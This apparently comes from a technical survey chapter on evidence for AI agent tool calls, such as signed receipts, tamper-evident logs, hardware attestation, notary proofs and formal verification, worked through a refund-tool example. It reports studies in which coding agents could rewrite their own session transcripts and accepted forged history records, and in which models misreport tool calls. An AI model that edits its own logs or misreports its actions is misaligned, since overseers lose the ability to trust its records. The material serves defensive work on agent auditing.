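The shop can't stage a refund on the payment processor's computers, but it can ask for better evidence about the tool that requests the refund. This evidence can concern a single call, such as a signature on the result, or the tool in general, such as a record of its tests.

| Evidence | What it shows | Whom the shop must trust | What it leaves open |
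| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receipt signed by the kernel | The kernel received this result for this request | Whoever controls the kernel and its key | Whether the result is true |
| Receipt signed by the payment processor | The processor said `completed` | The processor | Whether the money arrived |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the entries since a given time | Whoever keeps an outside copy of the log's fingerprint | Whether the entries were true, and whether any calls are missing |
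| Hardware attestation | A particular program produced the result | The chip maker or cloud provider | Whether the program is correct |
| Proof of a computation | The program's output follows from its inputs | The designers of the proof system | Whether the inputs were true |
| Proof of a server's response | The processor's server sent this reply | The processor, and usually a notary | Whether the reply was true |
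| Tests before admission | The tool worked on the inputs tested | Whoever judged the outputs | Other inputs and later changes |
| Proof about the tool's code | The code meets its specification on every input | The specification's author and the proof checker | Whether outside services behave as assumed |

### Signed receipts

A receipt is a signed record that a tool call took place and returned a particular result. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, where the agent's runtime acts as the action kernel. After running a tool, the runtime writes a receipt containing the tool's name, hashes of the arguments and the raw output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time. It signs the receipt with an HMAC, a short code computed from the data and a secret key. The model has no access to the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never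 happened.

The runtime then compares the model's answer with the receipts. Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. NabaOS caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It added less than 15 milliseconds per response. The detection rates measure how well it catches a model that misreports its tools. If `refund_order` returns a false `completed` and the model repeats it, the answer matches the receipt and the comparison finds no error.

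The printed signature formula covers the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It omits the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the signature. Under that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the number of results from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. A kernel should sign every field it relies on.

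An HMAC also can't settle a dispute with an outsider, because anyone who can check it has the key and could have forged it. A digital signature avoids this by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) compared the two methods on signed manifests, the records one agent uses to hand a task's requirements to another. Replaying 832 checks with digital signatures, using a separate signing key for each agent, gave the same verdicts as the original HMACs. Both methods rejected all 171 manifests that the experiment had altered after signing and accepted all 129 into which it had introduced an error before signing.

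Receipts have the same weakness. If the model misreads the complaint and refunds order `A-1024`, the kernel produces an authentic receipt for the wrong refund. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) instead describes a manifest, signed before execution, that records the request, the tool, its permitted scope and the applicable policy. The manifest is evidence of what the system authorised, but it can't show what the tool did.

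A receipt signed by the payment processor is stronger than one signed by the kernel, because a faulty tool can't forge the processor's signature. If the processor uses a different key for its test system, the signature would also expose a tool still connected to that system. But the signature shows only that the processor reported `completed`. The processor could be mistaken, or the customer's bank could return the money an hour later.

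The receipt must also belong to the right call. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, point out that a valid record of one run can end up attached to a claim from another. For example, last week's receipt for a 40.00 refund still has a valid signature today. Their receipts therefore cover the exact claim, the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the steps that led to the claim, in order. For a refund, the signed data should include the order number, the amount and the idempotency key.

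### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A signature makes it possible to detect that a receipt was altered, but not that one was deleted. A tamper-evident log makes both detectable. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. If someone changes entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later entry, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash would still notice.

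Finding out whether one entry belongs to a hash chain can mean checking much of the chain. A Merkle tree makes this faster by hashing the entries, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until only one hash, the root, is left. With four entries whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄,

root = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)).

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the kernel supplies *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂). The verifier hashes entry 3, combines it with these two values and compares the result with the root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof.

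Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a "sovereignty kernel" called PunkGo around such a log and measured its proofs on a desktop computer.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof | Median time to produce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 128 bytes | 0.03 ms |
| 100 | 7 | 224 bytes | 0.16 ms |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes | 1.4 ms |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes | 19.3 ms |

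The time grows much faster than the size because the prototype loads every stored hash before it builds a proof. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical. The median time to record an action was 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the kernel handled about 400 actions per second, which is plenty for one person's agent.

Zhang tested tamper detection by changing the third of five entries directly in the database. The proof for that entry then failed against the original root. But someone with full control of the computer could change the entry and rebuild the tree with a new root. Zhang excludes this attacker from the guarantees and suggests publishing the root outside the computer. If the shop sent its root to an auditor every hour, an intruder could secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last root was sent.

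By design, PunkGo's log also omits requests that the kernel refuses, so it would contain no trace of an agent's 50 attempts at forbidden refunds. PunkGo doesn't run tools either. The agent runs the command itself and submits an exit code and hashes of the input and output. The kernel checks that the required fields are present, have the right types and contain hashes in the right format. This is schema validation, and Zhang acknowledges that the kernel records what agents claim to have done. An agent could submit a well-formed record of a refund it never requested, and the log would protect that false record from tampering.

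### Agents that can edit their own history

A log is not reliable evidence of what an agent did if the agent can rewrite it. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, could rewrite their own session transcripts, which the agents store in ordinary files. In bypass mode, the most permissive setting tested, Claude Code and Codex CLI could. Gemini CLI refused, but only because a filter happened to block the form of shell command that the test used.

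The researchers also added forged records to saved sessions. When they resumed the sessions, each of the three agents loaded the forged record as a user message in all eight of its runs. The agents ignored records in the wrong format, so they checked a record's format but not its source. A support agent with the same flaw could resume a session with a forged message saying that the shop's owner had approved a refund.

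Li and colleagues recommend an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent, that links each action to the input that caused it. The kernel should also timestamp each entry from its own clock. In another of their experiments, agents accepted a forged time from a tool in all 15 runs.

Even a perfect outside log can contain an authentic record of a false report from a tool. When the researchers used Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task, the tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running.

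Few agent systems seem to produce tamper-evident or attested records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found little reporting of such records in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of which program ran, and in what environment. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the operating system can't read or change. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

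1. When a program loads, the environment computes a hash of it, called the measurement *m*.
2. The program takes an input *x*, produces an output *r* and computes *d* = hash(*x*, *r*).
3. The environment signs a document containing *m* and *d*, using a key that traces back to the chip maker or cloud provider.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the published program, and compares *d* with a hash of the input and output it received.

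Jin and colleagues used this to prove that an agent's answer had passed through a particular guardrail, a program that screens answers for safety or accuracy. They tried changing the guardrail's code, the signed document and the answer, and verification detected every change in 210 attempts.

Running inside Amazon's version of the environment made the agent and its guardrails 25% to 38% slower. Creating each document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, but the difference is only about $130 a month.

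The measurement in an attestation would reveal whether the refund tool's server runs the code the shop reviewed, which reading the source code can't show. But if the approved program sends refunds to the wrong order, the attestation would only confirm that the server was running that program.

Jin and colleagues stress that their system doesn't prove safety. One of their guardrails caught only 54% of unsafe content, and an unsafe answer that it let through would carry the same valid proof as a safe one. The attested program also called outside services, and the verifier must decide whether to trust them. For a refund, the payment processor would be one of these services.

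*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on how well the protected environment is built, whether the list of approved measurements is current, and how much one trusts the hardware vendor's attestation service. The system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), built for agents on shared scientific computers, instead attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what the shop wants to know, but the system can attest only to actions it can observe, which excludes those inside the payment processor.

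### Proofs of a computation or a server's response

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program produced a given output without revealing its private inputs, running it again or relying on trusted hardware. Most of the work on agents applies such proofs to the language model, where they are slow to generate. Basu reports that one recent system takes minutes per query and that an earlier one is thousands of times slower than running the model normally. A proof for `refund_order` should be much faster to generate, since the tool computes very little. But if the processor falsely replies `completed`, the proof will show only that the tool handled that reply correctly.

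Other proofs concern what a server sent. A tool normally connects to the payment processor over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. TLS lets the tool verify that it is connected to the real processor, but the tool can't use the TLS session to prove to anyone else what the processor replied. Both ends of the connection share the same session keys, so the tool could have written the reply itself.

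*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a method in which a third party, called a notary, takes part in the client's connection to a server. Neither the client nor the notary can complete the connection alone, and only the client can read the contents. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange, and the client can reveal selected parts of the exchange to a verifier. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that particular fields were in a server's response. A refund tool could use either approach to reveal the refund number, amount and status while hiding the customer's card details.

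*TessPay* (2026) applies notary proofs to payments between agents. It holds a buyer's money in escrow while another agent does the work, collects proofs of that agent's model and tool calls, and checks them before releasing the money. The proofs establish which services the agent contacted and what those services returned, but not whether the work is good.

These proofs are practical mainly for short extracts. According to *TrustedARI* (2026), proving an entire request and response has prohibitive cryptographic overhead. A notary that colluded with the tool could also help it forge a reply. If the shop has its own credentials for the payment processor, querying the processor directly is simpler and gives equally good evidence. Notary proofs are most useful when the tool runs on someone else's server and only that server can query the processor.

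### Pinning and testing a tool before use

The simplest check before admitting a tool is to pin it. The kernel stores the approved version number and hashes of the description and schemas, and refuses the tool if any of them changes. If the tool runs locally, the kernel can also store a hash of its code. Li and colleagues found that add-on skills for coding agents install without signatures, and they want agents to check signatures and pinned versions every time a tool loads.

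Whether a kernel can detect a changed tool depends on how it identifies the approved version. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a check that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before the agent runs. It identifies the prompt by its hash but the tools by their module and function names, so new code under an old name would presumably pass. Remote tools pose a similar problem, because the kernel can't hash code on someone else's server.

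Pinning a tool keeps it from changing, but someone has to run the tool to find out whether it works. In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested thousands of small mathematical tools that a language model had extracted from worked solutions. For each tool, a program generated five inputs that fit the tool's schema, including boundary values and random ones, and ran the tool on them. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B) then read the tool's description, inputs and outputs, and judged whether each output was correct. A tool passed only if every output was judged correct by at least two models. Tools that failed went to human inspection and repair, and were then tested again.

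Five inputs can't reveal much about rare faults. Suppose a tool is wrong on 10% of inputs and the tester picks five at random. The chance that all five miss the fault is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

so the tool will probably pass even if the judges are perfect. If the fault affects only 1% of inputs, the tester needs 299 random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Well-chosen boundary values improve these odds, but only for faults at the boundaries.

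The judges also make mistakes. Llama 3-8B solved only 14.6% of the benchmark's problems when it had the right tools and five irrelevant ones, although judging one small function is easier than solving a whole problem. A majority vote helps when models make different mistakes. But Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) warn in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that two AI systems can misread a claim in the same way and then agree.

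Testing `refund_order` is also harder than testing a mathematical function, where checking the output is enough. The shop would have to run the tool against a test system and inspect the resulting refunds. The tests should include declined payments and lost replies, since ordinary inputs are unlikely to reveal a tool that pays twice after a timeout.

Eigner and colleagues propose five criteria for admitting tools, in their case tools that check research results produced by AI:

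- The tool has documented semantics, so that people can say exactly what its verdict means.
- It has a validation record suited to its kind, such as a well-tested library of algorithms.
- It has version numbers, so that someone can repeat a run.
- The agent can read its complete output, including warnings and failures, through a documented interface such as MCP.
- Its verdicts have a known ground of trust, which may be formal proof, exact arithmetic, numerical computation with stated tolerances, or simulation with controlled error.

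A shared interface can meet the fourth criterion for a whole collection of tools, but someone has to establish the others for each tool separately. With some effort, the shop could make `refund_order` meet the first four. None of the fifth criterion's grounds applies to a payment, because the shop ultimately has to trust the processor's report of the result.

### Proving the tool's code correct

A test covers a few inputs, but a formal proof can show that a program meets its specification on every input. A small trusted program checks the proof, as in *Agenra*, so the shop doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

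According to Zhang, the developers of the seL4 operating system kernel proved that its code works as specified and keeps programs within their permissions. IronFleet gave a similar proof for distributed systems, connecting an abstract specification to a protocol and then to the code. PunkGo hasn't reached this standard, because Zhang gives proof sketches for its five main properties and leaves machine-checked proofs for later.

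For `refund_order`, the specification could say that each call sends at most one refund request, copies the order and amount from *a*, changes no other records, and returns `completed` only if the processor replies `completed`. A proof that the tool meets this specification would rule out several of the failures described earlier, including the overwritten address and the second request after a timeout. It couldn't rule out a processor that replies `completed` and does nothing, because the proof doesn't cover the processor's code.

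The specification can also be wrong. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim a person cares about from the artefact a tool checks. A proof checker's verdict is reliable for the artefact, but it doesn't show that the artefact matches the claim. They cite a formal version of a mathematical argument in which an estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives where the original had *m* + 4, a difference the proof checker could not detect. Similarly, suppose the shop specifies that no refund may exceed the price of the order, and someone proves that the tool obeys this rule. The tool could still refund 40.00 twice on a 60.00 order, because the specification limits each refund and not the total.

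### When the service behind the tool changes

A shop can keep `refund_order` unchanged after it passes its tests, but it can't stop the payment processor from changing. Suppose the processor starts reading amounts in cents. The tool still sends 40, the processor refunds 0.40, and the tool returns the 40.00 it copied from the request. The tool's version number, schema hash and measurement stay the same. A proof about its code also remains valid, although the proof's assumption about the processor is now false.

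The meaning of a word can change too. If the processor once used `completed` only after the customer's bank had accepted the money, and now uses it as soon as a request arrives, its signed receipts will look the same and still fit the output schema, but they will no longer show that the bank accepted the money.

The tools in *TOOLMATH* avoid this problem because they are fixed functions that run locally. For a tool that depends on a live service, the shop has to repeat the tests. It could refund a small purchase to its own bank account every day, compare the bank statement with the tool's result, and suspend the tool if they differ. But if the shop makes 1,000 refunds a day, nearly 1,000 customers could receive 0.40 instead of 40.00 before the next daily test, and more while the shop waits for the bank statement, so live refunds would still need read-back checks.
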